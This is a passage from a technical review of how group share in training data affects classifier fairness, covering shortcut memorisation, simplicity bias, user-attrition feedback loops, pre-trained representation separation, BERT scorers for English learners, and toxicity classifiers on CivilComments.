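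All of these models were trained on a reweighted loss, which gives every cell the same total weight. With the ordinary average loss, worst-group error was high at every model size. The experiments therefore show that a large model can lose the benefit of reweighting, not that enlarging an ordinarily trained classifier makes it worse for the minority.

A large model can reach zero training error in two ways. It can use the shortcut and memorise the examples where the shortcut fails, or it can use the real features and memorise the examples where those are too noisy. Training tends toward the solution with less to memorise. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, the shortcut was wrong for 10%, or 300, while the best rule using the real features would be wrong on about 16%, or 476. By this rough count, using the shortcut leaves less to memorise. Large models did use it, and their worst-group error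 levelled off at around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. In a balanced version of the simulation, the shortcut would be wrong for half of the examples, or 1,500, so using the real features would leave less to memorise. Larger models had the lowest worst-group error in that version.

In Sagawa and colleagues' linear version of the problem, each example has so many random noise features that no two examples have similar noise. The model can memorise an example by adding a weight in the direction of that example's noise, which corrects its prediction for that example and barely affects any other. This fixes the training error without helping on new examples from the same group, and it increases the squared length of the weight vector. For a model that relies on the shortcut, the squared length can be as small as a constant plus a multiple of $n_{\min}$, the number of minority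 examples, but for a model that relies only on the real feature, it is at least a multiple of $n$, the number of all examples. When a linear model can fit all its training data, gradient descent on the usual loss converges to the direction of the shortest weight vector that separates the labels with a fixed margin. If the minority is small enough, that vector uses the shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group error of a sufficiently large model is then at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. The conditions are extreme. The minority must have at least 100 examples but make up no more than one in 2,001, so the theorem applies only to training sets of about 200,000 examples or more. The simulation is better evidence than the theorem that the problem arises at a 90/10 split.

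### Equal numbers, unequal difficulty

The shortcut argument requires a minority for which the shortcut fails. But a gap can also widen between groups of equal size, with no shortcut, if the task is harder for one of them. Bell and Sagun's *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* attributes this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complex ones.

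Researchers built a two-label image task from two groups of the same size. The easy group required separating flowers from aquatic mammals, and the hard group required separating medium-sized mammals from carnivores. The researchers first trained a separate network on each group to measure the accuracy gap, then trained one network on both. The joint network eventually labelled every training image correctly, though it took longer on the hard group. On test images, the gap between the groups was wider than with separate networks, mainly because accuracy on the hard group was lower.

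Repeating this with 30 pairs of groups gave an amplification factor (the joint gap divided by the separate gap) of 1.19 (±0.12) for ResNet18, so a 10-point gap between separate networks would become about 12 points in a joint one. The factor was 0.84 (±0.04) for LeNet, an older and much smaller network. The LeNet networks were inaccurate on both groups, which may be why joint training didn't widen the gap.

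The same comparison on real groups gave uneven results. The earlier finding about faces annotated as Black came from a ResNet18 trained to estimate age, with the same number of photographs and the same age distribution for each annotated race. Joint training widened that group's gap with all but one of the other groups. For faces annotated as white, the gaps were smaller than expected from separate training. Adding photographs of Black faces until that group was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others narrowed its gaps. So extra examples can help a group even when it already has as many as the others.

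Developers may not be able to tell in advance which group will be harder to classify. Across pairs of image classes, the distance between the classes' average images explained only about 6% of the variation in ResNet accuracy, and the order of difficulty changed from one model to another.

### Whether larger models help

The results on model size are mixed. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, larger models did worse on the minority. In Bell and Sagun's balanced task, widening ResNet18 lowered the amplification factor almost to 1. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that larger models did not hurt worst-group accuracy under the ordinary average loss, and that larger pre-trained models consistently improved it on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs.

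*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory that covers both the memorisation and the simplicity results. The paper analyses a linear model that predicts a number from randomly mixed features, and derives each group's expected squared error as the data and model grow in proportion. As in the earlier image experiments, it divides the gap in a joint model by the gap between two separate models. The result depends largely on the number of features per training example and the number of weights per training example.

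When there were more features than examples, large joint models widened the error gap even if the groups were equal in size and had no spurious feature. The gap widened most when the number of features was close to the number of examples. When there were fewer features than examples, the joint model's gap generally shrank as the model grew, but it levelled off above zero. Subramonian and colleagues also imitated the shortcut problem by giving one group features that the other lacked. In some of these settings, the minority's error stayed above the majority's no matter how large the model became.

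In the theory, larger models do not always help, because a larger model can narrow the gap, widen it or leave part of it in place, depending on how much data there is for each feature. This does not directly contradict the improvements on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, which came from pre-trained networks, because the theory's random features have no equivalent of pre-training. The timing also differs from Bell and Sagun's experiments, where amplification peaked early in training. In the theory, a short run produces almost no amplification, and large models develop it later. Subramonian and colleagues caution that networks with nonlinear layers may behave differently.

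A joint model can also narrow a gap. In another experiment, Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red training examples and 25% of the green ones. Separate networks for each colour differed widely in accuracy. A joint network had a much smaller gap, because digit shapes don't depend on colour and the cleaner red examples helped it classify the green ones. The total count in Rolf and colleagues' formula represents this benefit.

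### When badly served users leave

So far the number of examples has been fixed. In a service that retrains on its users' data, the classifier's errors can change it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this in rounds. If $N_g$ is the number of users from group $g$, $R_g$ their average loss, $\nu(R_g)$ the fraction who stay and $b_g$ the number who join, then:

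$$N_g^{\text{next}} = N_g\,\nu(R_g) + b_g$$

Suppose 1,000 people from each group join in every round, and the fraction of each group that leaves equals that group's error rate. A group with a 20% error rate settles at 5,000 users, and a group with a 40% error rate settles at 2,500. The second group now supplies a third of the training data instead of half, so retraining may raise its error rate further.

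Whether the loop keeps increasing the imbalance depends on how strongly the mix of groups affects the error rates. In the earlier cutoff example, a 75/25 split gave error rates of 16.4% and 22.6%. If the two groups joined at equal rates, those errors would sustain only a 58/42 split, so the groups would drift back toward equal size.

In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, by contrast, any small advantage in group size grows until almost all the remaining users belong to one group. A service makes a single numerical prediction for everyone, but the right value is 1 for group A and −1 for group B. The loss is the squared error, and a fraction $e^{-R}$ of each group's users stay, where $R$ is the group's loss. When the groups are equal in size, the best prediction is 0 and both have the same loss. When the split is 60/40 in favor of A, the best prediction is 0.2 and the losses are 0.64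 for A and 1.44 for B. If those losses stayed fixed, the split would settle at about 62/38. Likewise, the losses at 70/30 lead to 74/26, and those at 90/10 lead to 96/4.

A classifier that starts out fair can become unfair through retraining. In the main simulation, both groups began with 1,000 users, and one decision boundary was accurate for both. Random fluctuations eventually left one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger group. After 500 rounds, hardly any users from the smaller group remained.

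Evidence from real people covers only parts of this loop. Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on tweets with different shares of African-American English and Standard American English. They paid 1,000 participants to retype tweets in one dialect or the other, then asked them whether they would keep using the system. This measured how stated willingness to stay varied with the training mix, but the researchers simulated the later rounds because a full online experiment would have cost too much. The assigned tweets also may not have been in the participants' own dialect.

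Later work on recommendation systems still relies on simulation to study the full loop. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), one group fell from about half of a simulated platform's users to 8.9%. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates a similar decline, starting from 495 users in one group and 505 in the other. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports a randomised test on a live platform, in which a new ranking model increased the number of users who returned the next day. This result supports the assumption that better predictions keep users, but the test did not compare groups or follow them through retraining.

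## When the pre-trained model makes group share matter

Alloula and colleagues found that some groups' accuracy did not depend on their share of the training data, although the average loss, slow learning and scarce examples all suggest that a classifier should do better on a group as its share grows. They propose that the effect of share depends on the pre-trained model, and that share matters when the model represents two groups differently even though their examples have the same correct label.

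### How accuracy changed with group share

The experiments covered four tasks with two labels each: telling odd digits from even ones in images coloured red or green, detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, detecting malignant lesions in photographs of skin, and detecting toxicity in CivilComments, a benchmark of online comments labelled with the identities they mention. For each task, Alloula and colleagues trained starting models on a random sample of the data, then fine-tuned them on the equal-sized mixes described earlier, which range from 0% to 100% of one group. They repeated this for several ways of splitting each dataset into two groups, including a random split as a control.

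For each split, they fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share and averaged the two slopes. The table shows some of these averages as the percentage-point gain in accuracy when a group's share rises from 0% to 100%. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives.

| Dataset | Groups | Last-layer training | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
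| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Female or male | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Skin images | Source of the image | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| Skin images | Female or male | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Skin images | Random split | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 0.0 | 9.4 |
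| Comments | Mentions race or not | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Comments | Random split | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Random splits gave slopes of up to one point in either direction, so smaller slopes could be due to chance. Patients' sex and race made no clear difference on the X-rays, while the source of a skin image made a large difference. Accuracy on one source was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning data included none of its images. Accuracy on X-rays of older patients was about the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any.

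The X-ray model had already learned the task from 33,237 images in their natural mix before it was fine-tuned on 22,353 more, so it had seen even a group whose share of the fine-tuning data was 0%. These experiments therefore show what happens when a group is missing from later training, which is a milder test than leaving it out altogether.

A straight line also understates the harm of having almost no examples. When a group's share was below 10% or above 90%, the loss changed about twice as fast with share as it did over the whole range.

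### Rarity, difficulty and class imbalance

None of three plausible factors explained in every dataset which groups benefited most from extra data: rarity in earlier training, poor performance by the starting model, or very uneven labels. For example, X-rays showing support devices made up less than 20% of the earlier training data, yet the loss on them did not fall as their share of the fine-tuning data rose.

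The three explanations fit some datasets better than others. In the skin images, the measures for all three had correlations of about 0.1 or less with the change in loss. In the X-rays, the starting model's accuracy on a group had a moderate correlation of 0.52. In CivilComments, the correlations were 0.93 for the starting model's accuracy and −0.95 for class imbalance. Share mattered most there for the splits by mention of race and of sexual orientation. Comments that mention either were toxic 26% of the time, compared with 10% or 11% for other comments. We therefore can't tell from CivilComments whether separate representations, difficulty or label rates made share matter.

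### Total variation distance and the accuracy bound

To measure how differently a model represents two groups, Alloula and colleagues use total variation distance. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same region $S$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_S \left|P(S) - Q(S)\right|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Alloula and colleagues compare examples with the same label, since two groups could otherwise look different just because one has more positives.

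In the earlier cutoff example, good answers had an average $x$ of 1 for other pupils and 0 for English learners. The region above 0.5 contains 69% of the other pupils' good answers and 31% of the English learners'. No other region gives a larger difference, so the distance is 0.38. The distance is the same for weak answers.

The theorem covers two classifiers that share a fixed representation and differ only in how they turn it into a label. Suppose that, for each label, the distance between the groups is at most $\varepsilon$. Each classifier assigns a positive label to some region of the representation space. For either label, the fraction of one group's examples in that region is within $\varepsilon$ of the fraction for everyone. So each classifier's balanced accuracy on the group is within $\varepsilon$ of its overall balanced accuracy. Going from one classifier to the other can add this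 discrepancy twice, which gives:

$$\left|\mathrm{Acc}'_g - \mathrm{Acc}''_g\right| \;\leq\; 2\varepsilon + \left|\mathrm{Acc}' - \mathrm{Acc}''\right|$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 0.1 points, accuracy on either group can change by at most 4.1 points, whatever mix of groups the developer used. In the experiments, overall accuracy varied little with the mix, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points or less on the three real datasets.

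By similar reasoning, a classifier's true-positive rates for two groups can differ by no more than the distance between their positives. In the cutoff example, this limit is 38 points, and the widest gap in the table is 34.

The bound on changes in accuracy can be very loose. Training that scorer only on English learners instead of only on other pupils would move its cutoff from 0 to −1 and raise accuracy on English learners by about 10 points. With equal numbers of both groups in the test set, the bound would allow a change of 77 points. A small distance therefore guarantees that group share has little effect on accuracy, but a large distance doesn't guarantee that the effect is large.

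Balanced accuracy can also hide a change in which answers are misclassified. Suppose two groups have identical representations for each label, and a stricter cutoff lowers the share of good answers correctly accepted by 10 percentage points but raises the share of weak answers correctly rejected by 10 points. Balanced accuracy stays the same. In a group where 90% of answers are weak, ordinary accuracy rises by 8 points, although pupils who wrote good answers are worse off.

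### Colour and digit range

The coloured digits show the idea most clearly, because colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is odd or even. A network that has learned the task can represent a red 4 and a green 4 in nearly the same way. But it has to identify the digit, so it represents digits below 5 differently from higher ones.

The measured distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits. The red-green distance was close to that for a random split. When Alloula and colleagues cut the share of low or high digits in the fine-tuning data, accuracy on those digits dropped sharply, but cutting the share of red or green digits made almost no difference. The groups in both splits had the same label rates, the same accuracy before fine-tuning and the same share of the earlier training data, so this contrast would not be expected under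 any of the other three explanations.

### Tests on larger models

In the three real datasets, the loss changed more with group share when the pre-trained model separated the groups more. Groups defined by image features, such as the X-ray view, were usually more separated than groups defined by demographic attributes.

This relationship concerns the loss, which can change without changing the predicted labels. With last-layer training on CivilComments, where groups were defined by whether a comment mentioned sexual orientation, the loss fell by 0.026 as a group's share rose from 0% to 100%, but balanced accuracy stayed the same. In such cases, separation predicts the classifier's confidence but not the size of the error gap.

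Alloula and colleagues also tested two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images for more general purposes. These models are a better test of ordinary fine-tuning because they had not already learned the same task from the same dataset. The researchers trained a new last layer on 16,000 X-rays to detect the fluid. Correlations between group separation and the effect of group share ranged from 0.60 to 0.95 across the two models and several measures of distance. Balancing the X-ray views or scanning procedures raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing sex or race had little effect. When they fine-tuned CheXagent with LoRA at rank 16, the correlation was 0.78.

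The number of splits limits how much these correlations can show. With about ten splits, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.60, in one direction or the other, roughly one time in 20. The splits also overlap, since they divide the same patients in different ways. (Portable scanners, for instance, are likely to be more common for patients who cannot stand.)

### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

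A group's share of the training data mattered more when training could change more of the network. For the source of skin images, the same change in share affected the loss ten times as much in full fine-tuning as in last-layer training. For the X-ray view, it affected the loss about four times as much. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effect was again roughly ten times as large as in last-layer training.

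One reason is that last-layer training can only reweight existing features, which limits how much a skewed dataset can change the model's behaviour. Training from scratch also removes the earlier stage in which the model saw every group. The relationship with separation remained in both full fine-tuning and training from scratch, but the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, and the lowest could easily be due to chance.

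Separation stayed about the same after full fine-tuning, whatever the mix of groups in the training data, so measuring it before fine-tuning is still useful. Alloula and colleagues suggest that this is because the groups need different features. For example, fluid looks different in frontal and side X-rays, so a model that handles both has to keep the two views separate.

Other research supports the idea that pre-training can help a model generalise to a group missing from the fine-tuning data. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model to classify hair colour using only photographs of women. It was more accurate on men than a model trained from scratch would be expected to be with the same accuracy on women. However, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared image models on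 seven datasets, with and without pre-training, and found that pre-training improved results overall and for the worst-off group but did not consistently narrow the gap between groups.

The contents of the pre-training data can also matter more than the weak correlations with rarity suggest. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023), Wang and Russakovsky built labels out of two subcategories, such as "light hair" from blond and brown hair. They pre-trained one model on the first subcategory and another on the second, then fine-tuned both on 128 images that included equal numbers of positives from each. Even after this balanced fine-tuning, the model that had not seen the second subcategory in pre-training had an AUC on it that was 0.124 lower on average. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative. The other experiments fine-tuned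 on thousands of examples, and their starting models had seen at least some examples from every group.

### Separation that does not matter

Group share may have no effect even when a model separates two groups clearly. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a representation with one part that depends only on the label and another that depends only on an attribute, such as the background of a bird photograph. Its equations imply that if both labels are equally common on each background, the best classifier ignores the background. A dataset with 45% waterbirds over water, 45% landbirds over water and 5% of each over land would then produce the same classifier as one with 25% of each combination, however clearly the model separates the backgrounds.

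Pan and colleagues also found that equal shares are often unnecessary. They fully fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, and BERT on 343 mixes of cells per dataset, and many unbalanced mixes matched or beat the balanced one. On a version of Waterbirds, average accuracy across the four cells was 95.3% for the balanced mix. The best mixes, each trained three times, averaged between 95.4% and 96.5%. Every mix drew at least 1.6% of its examples from each cell, so they did not test what happens when a cell is missing.

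*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) points out that large separation also lets a model learn a separate rule for each group, which made share irrelevant in the earlier cutoff example. Share can still matter more for separated groups, because a model cannot learn a group's own rule from data with few or no examples of that group.

### Problems with measuring separation

The distance that Alloula and colleagues measured differs from how easily a classifier can identify a group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* covers medical-image datasets in which classifiers identified group membership with AUCs from 0.642 to 0.986. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used Rad-DINO, a model related to one of the two radiology models above. A linear classifier could identify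 patients' sex from Rad-DINO's representation with an AUC of 0.997. Yet balancing the sexes made little difference in the radiology experiments, which used the same collection of X-rays.

The way Alloula and colleagues estimated the distance may explain the contrast. They used histograms to calculate the distance between the groups on each number in the representation separately, then averaged the results. But many small differences can add up to a large one. If the groups' averages differed by a tenth of a standard deviation on each of 768 independent numbers, the distance on each would be 0.04, but the distance between the full representations would be about 0.83. The theorem requires the distance between the full representations, so bounds calculated from the average, most of which fell between 0 and 0.25, may be too low. The average can still be a useful predictor, but the theorem's guarantee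 no longer applies.

Small groups create the opposite error, because chance differences between their histograms make the groups look further apart than they are. If two identical groups had 60 examples each, spread evenly over 50 bins, the estimated distance would average almost 0.5. In the skin images, where the smallest group had 60 examples, even a random split had an estimated distance above 0.25. A developer measuring how far BERT separates English learners' good answers from other pupils' good answers would face the same problem, because there may be only a handful of good answers from English learners.

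Strong separation does not imply a wide performance gap either. Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on different layers of Rad-DINO. Race was hardest to predict from the early layers, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88 compared with about 0.95 for the late layers, yet the early layers produced the largest differences in performance between groups. They did not vary the groups' shares, so their results are evidence against using separation to predict a gap, but not against using it to predict the effect of share.

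### Forcing the groups together

To test whether separation causes the effect, Alloula and colleagues trained X-ray models with a penalty that pushed the groups' average representations closer together for each label. The penalty does not address differences in how much the groups' features vary. They used five splits with high separation, including age, X-ray view and scanning procedure.

The penalty reduced the measured distance from 0.995 to 0.87. The change in group accuracy across different shares fell from 1.0 percentage point to zero, as the hypothesis predicts. But overall accuracy also fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, a much larger change than the one-point effect the penalty removed.

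The result is weak evidence of a causal link. A distance of 0.87 is still close to complete separation, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that distance. The penalty may also have removed features the model needed to detect the fluid, leaving fewer useful features for later fine-tuning. Alloula and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and did not intend the penalty as a practical remedy.

### Broad groups and small effects

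All these results depend on how the researchers defined the groups. A model may be insensitive to the balance of white and non-white patients but sensitive to the share of one ethnic group among the non-white patients. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, found that the choice of groups also affects how well attempts to reduce bias work, and that some groupings gave worse results than no intervention.

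The ranking of attributes is the most useful finding for a developer with a limited budget. In the radiology models, separation correctly predicted that balancing X-ray views would help more than balancing sex or race. It did not predict the best share for any group, and Alloula and colleagues warn that a precise target, such as 35% women and 65% men, would probably be unreliable. Counting a group's examples may not work any better. In intensive-care data, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found that the amount of data a source had for a group did not predict how adding it would change accuracy for that group.

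## Experiments with fine-tuned language models

Two studies of California's science test tested scorers similar to the one used as an example so far. Both fine-tuned BERT on eighth-grade answers that human raters had marked 0, 1 or 2, and several researchers worked on both. Their conclusions conflict more than their results do. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, concluded that the mix of pupils in the training data did not distort scores unless answers were very scarce. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a scorer trained on the natural mix of pupils widened the gap between the groups on every question they tested.

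### Four training mixes of the same size

Guo and colleagues used 21 questions and trained four scorers for each. One learned only from English learners' answers and one only from other pupils' answers. The third learned from the natural mix, about 15% English learners, and the fourth from equal numbers of each. All four training sets were the same size, which the supply of English learners' answers determined. Every scorer then marked test answers in the natural mix. (Pupils who had once been English learners but had since become fluent counted as other pupils.)

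The questions came in three tiers, with about 30,000, 1,000 or 200 answers by English learners. The abstract lists ten questions in the largest tier and six in the smallest, but the methods section reverses these numbers. The statistics fit the methods section. Guo and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean consistently in one direction. With $n$ pairs, its exact two-sided p-value cannot be lower than $2/2^n$. They report p = 0.002 for the smallest tier, which is the minimum for ten questions and below the minimum of 0.031 for six.

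The table gives medians across the questions in each tier. The score gap is other pupils' average mark minus English learners' average mark.

| | Human raters | Natural mix | Equal mix | English learners only | Other pupils only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 30,000 tier | – | 93.1% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy, 1,000 tier | – | 81.9% | 86.6% | 80.2% | 81.9% |
| Accuracy, 200 tier | – | 76.1% | 76.4% | 53.9% | 74.3% |
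| Score gap, 30,000 tier | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Score gap, 1,000 tier | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Score gap, 200 tier | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Guo and colleagues found no significant differences in the two larger tiers. Even leaving English learners out of training barely changed the medians. In the smallest tier, the equal mix and the learners-only set produced significantly smaller score gaps than the human raters did (p = 0.004 and 0.002), while the other two training sets did not. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend large training sets with natural proportions.

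A smaller score gap does not necessarily mean fairer marks for English learners. A scorer that gives everyone the same mark has a gap of zero, and the learners-only scorer had a gap of zero on one question. These scorers were inaccurate for all students, with a median accuracy of 54%. English learners' answers mostly earn low marks, so a training set of 200 may contain too few good answers for a scorer to learn from.

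Training on the equal mix gave the same accuracy as training on the natural mix, but it produced a score gap well below the one in human scores. Guo and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether it raised English learners' marks, lowered other pupils' marks, or did both. Until this is known, the result is a weak reason to prefer the natural mix.

### What the tests could have missed

The 1,000 tier had five questions, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.0625, and no distortion there, however large, could have been significant at the usual 0.05 level. In the largest tier, which had six questions, the gap would have had to move in the same direction on all six to be significant. The smallest tier had more questions, but the test still had little power. The natural mix and the learners-only set differed by 22 points in median accuracy there, yet the test gave p = 0.275.

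The accuracy figures have a different problem, because they are given only for both groups combined. English learners wrote only about 15% of the answers, so a one-point gain among other pupils would cancel out a loss of nearly six points among English learners. The natural and other-pupils-only scorers could therefore have had quite different accuracy for English learners but almost the same overall accuracy.

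### High-scoring English learners

Wang and colleagues chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each. They set aside 70% of the answers for training but used only 1% of those, or roughly 1,400 answers per question, about 200 of them by English learners. The full data had 713 to 3,658 high-scoring English learners per question, so each small training set would have had between about five and 26. The test sets stayed large, with roughly 110 to 550 high-scoring English learners. This design simulates scarce training data without the usual problem of equally scarce test data.

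They trained ten scorers per question and measured amplification, which here means how much wider the gap between the groups' rates of top marks was under the scorers than under human marking. Amplification was positive on all five questions, ranging from 0.73 to 1.56 percentage points, an increase of 3.4% to 9.0% over the existing gap. The gap in average marks also grew on every question, by 0.003 to 0.028 of a mark.

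These training sets were close in size and composition to the natural mixes in Guo and colleagues' middle tier. In that tier, the median score gap was 0.016 wider than under human marking, which is well within the range that Wang and colleagues found. Guo and colleagues' test would also have missed the later result, because an exact Wilcoxon test across five questions gives p = 0.0625 even if the gap widens on all five.

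Wang and colleagues did get significant results (p < 0.01 on every question) because they tested across training runs instead of across questions. This shows that the gap widens again when someone retrains a scorer for one of these five questions, but it is weaker evidence about other questions. Still, the earlier study gives no good reason to doubt an effect of this size.

An average amplification of 1.2 points could reflect a high error rate among high-scoring English learners, because they are a small part of their group. Suppose 4% of English learners deserve the top mark on a question. If missed top marks among English learners accounted for all 1.2 points, the scorer would be denying the top mark to 30% of those who had earned it. But it might be denying the mark to none of them if the 1.2 points came from undeserved top marks for other pupils. Wang and colleagues' main results do not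 distinguish between these cases, and neither does the scorers' overall accuracy of 89% to 94%.

The experiment also does not establish what caused the amplification. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the average loss and the scarcity of high-scoring English learners, but they did not compare the natural mix with a balanced set of the same size. They also stopped training once overall validation accuracy had gone three epochs without improving. The earlier experiment with BERT showed that this practice can end training while the model is still improving on minority examples, so longer training might have removed part of the effect.

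### Adding 20 answers

Wang and colleagues then added 20 answers from high-scoring English learners to each training set. To get these answers, they either repeated ones already in the set, had GPT-4o paraphrase those, took new real ones from the unused training data, or generated synthetic ones with their own method, BRIDGE.

High-scoring answers by pupils who are not English learners are plentiful, as are English learners' answers in general, so BRIDGE combines the two. GPT-4o takes the scientific content of a high-scoring answer from the first group and rewrites it in the style of a real answer by an English learner. A second model, trained on real and generated answers, estimates the probability that a pupil wrote the new answer. BRIDGE discards answers with a probability of 0.6 or less and labels the rest as high-scoring answers by English learners.

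The table gives amplification in percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

| Question | Nothing added | Repeated | Paraphrased | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

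Repeating answers made almost no difference on average, and paraphrasing made things slightly worse. This is consistent with the main problem being a lack of information about how English learners write good answers, because copies give existing answers more weight in the loss without adding anything new. Adding real answers reduced amplification by about a quarter and adding synthetic ones reduced it by about 44%, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.25 percentage points.

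On question 4, none of the additions reduced amplification. Repeating and paraphrasing raised it by 28% and 43%, and even the real answers raised it slightly. The scorer with no additions did better than with either real or synthetic answers, though Wang and colleagues correctly point out that the synthetic answers did as well as the real ones. Results on this question varied enough between runs that the small increases could be due to chance.

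Chance could also explain some of the improvements. Wang and colleagues report significant reductions on questions 1 and 5 but call the result on question 3 inconclusive. But for amplification on question 5, the published means and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.06 if one treats the two sets of runs as independent, so that reduction is also uncertain.

The method requires separating an answer's content from its style. As evidence that this is possible, Wang and colleagues show that a linear classifier can tell English learners' answers from other pupils' answers with the same mark, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83. They reason that answers with the same mark have similar content, so the remaining difference must be style. But a three-point scale is coarse, so two answers with the same mark can contain different ideas.

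The filter mattered most on question 3, where the researchers' spot checks found fewer good synthetic answers. Amplification there was 0.71 points without the filter and 0.31 with it. However, the filter checks only whether an answer looks like a student's work, not whether it sounds like an English learner's or whether the rewriting preserved the scientific content. Every answer that passes automatically gets the top mark.

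### Toxicity classifiers and identity mentions

The science experiments define groups by who wrote the answers, while CivilComments defines them by the identity a comment mentions, regardless of who wrote it. In earlier experiments, Alloula and colleagues varied the shares of such comments and found effects of several percentage points under full fine-tuning. Studies from 2026 describe the gaps in ordinary training in more detail but do not vary the shares.

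Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on about 269,000 comments and measured accuracy for each of the 16 combinations of eight identities and two labels. BERT's average accuracy was 92.6%, but it correctly classified only 59.0% of toxic comments mentioning Christians, its lowest accuracy for any combination.

RoBERTa did slightly worse than BERT, with 55.7% in its worst cell. On HANS, whose sentence pairs are designed to make word overlap misleading, RoBERTa did better, with 74.5% against about 52% for BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pre-training helps against the word-overlap shortcut but does not separate identity from toxicity. A comparison of two models is only suggestive, but it is some evidence against assuming that a better pre-trained model will narrow every gap.

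They also tested whether the classifiers use identity words as evidence. A language model proposed surface patterns that might predict the label, and statistical tests narrowed them to ten, six of which included identity words. GPT-4o then edited comments to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and a second model checked the edits. For all ten patterns, the edits lowered both classifiers' probability for the label associated with the pattern. Many edits removed several patterns at once, so these results overstate the effect of each. When the edits targeted one pattern at a time, BERT still relied on nine of the ten.

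Surana (2026) gives results for each identity in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned for two epochs on 160,000 comments. It misclassified 5.35% of the test comments overall. The error gap below is the difference in error between comments that mention an identity and comments that mention none.

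| Identity mentioned | Test comments | Error gap | AUC within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 19.9 points | 0.763 |
| Black | 146 | 16.7 points | 0.756 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 16.5 points | 0.848 |
| Jewish | 83 | 11.6 points | 0.885 |
| Muslim | 247 | 9.3 points | 0.868 |
| Male | 506 | 5.1 points | 0.910 |
| Christian | 474 | 3.8 points | 0.933 |
| Female | 566 | 3.6 points | 0.902 |

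The classifier misclassified between 20% and 25% of the comments mentioning white people. The three identities with the most comments have the smallest gaps, as one would expect if having more comments reduced the gap. But the identity with the largest gap has more than three times as many comments as the Jewish group. The estimates are also imprecise, with a margin of error of about five percentage points for comments mentioning white people and eight for those mentioning Jewish people.

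The AUC in the last column helps narrow down the cause. It measures how well the classifier separates toxic from non-toxic comments within one group, so neither a badly placed cutoff nor a high rate of toxic comments lowers it. AUC is about 0.76 for comments mentioning white or Black people, compared with 0.93 for those mentioning Christians. The classifier is therefore worse at telling toxic from non-toxic comments about race, and moving its cutoff would not fix that. These figures don't show whether the cause is too few examples, harder comments or less consistent labels.

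Surana also compared non-toxic comments that mention an identity with toxic ones that mention none. The classifier scored the non-toxic comment as more toxic 22% of the time when that comment mentioned white people and about 9% of the time when it mentioned Christians. A classifier can score harmless comments about an identity too high relative to other comments and still miss many toxic ones, which was the type of error in BERT's worst cell. It can miss them because toxic comments are rare in the training data and few scores reach the usual cutoff of one half.

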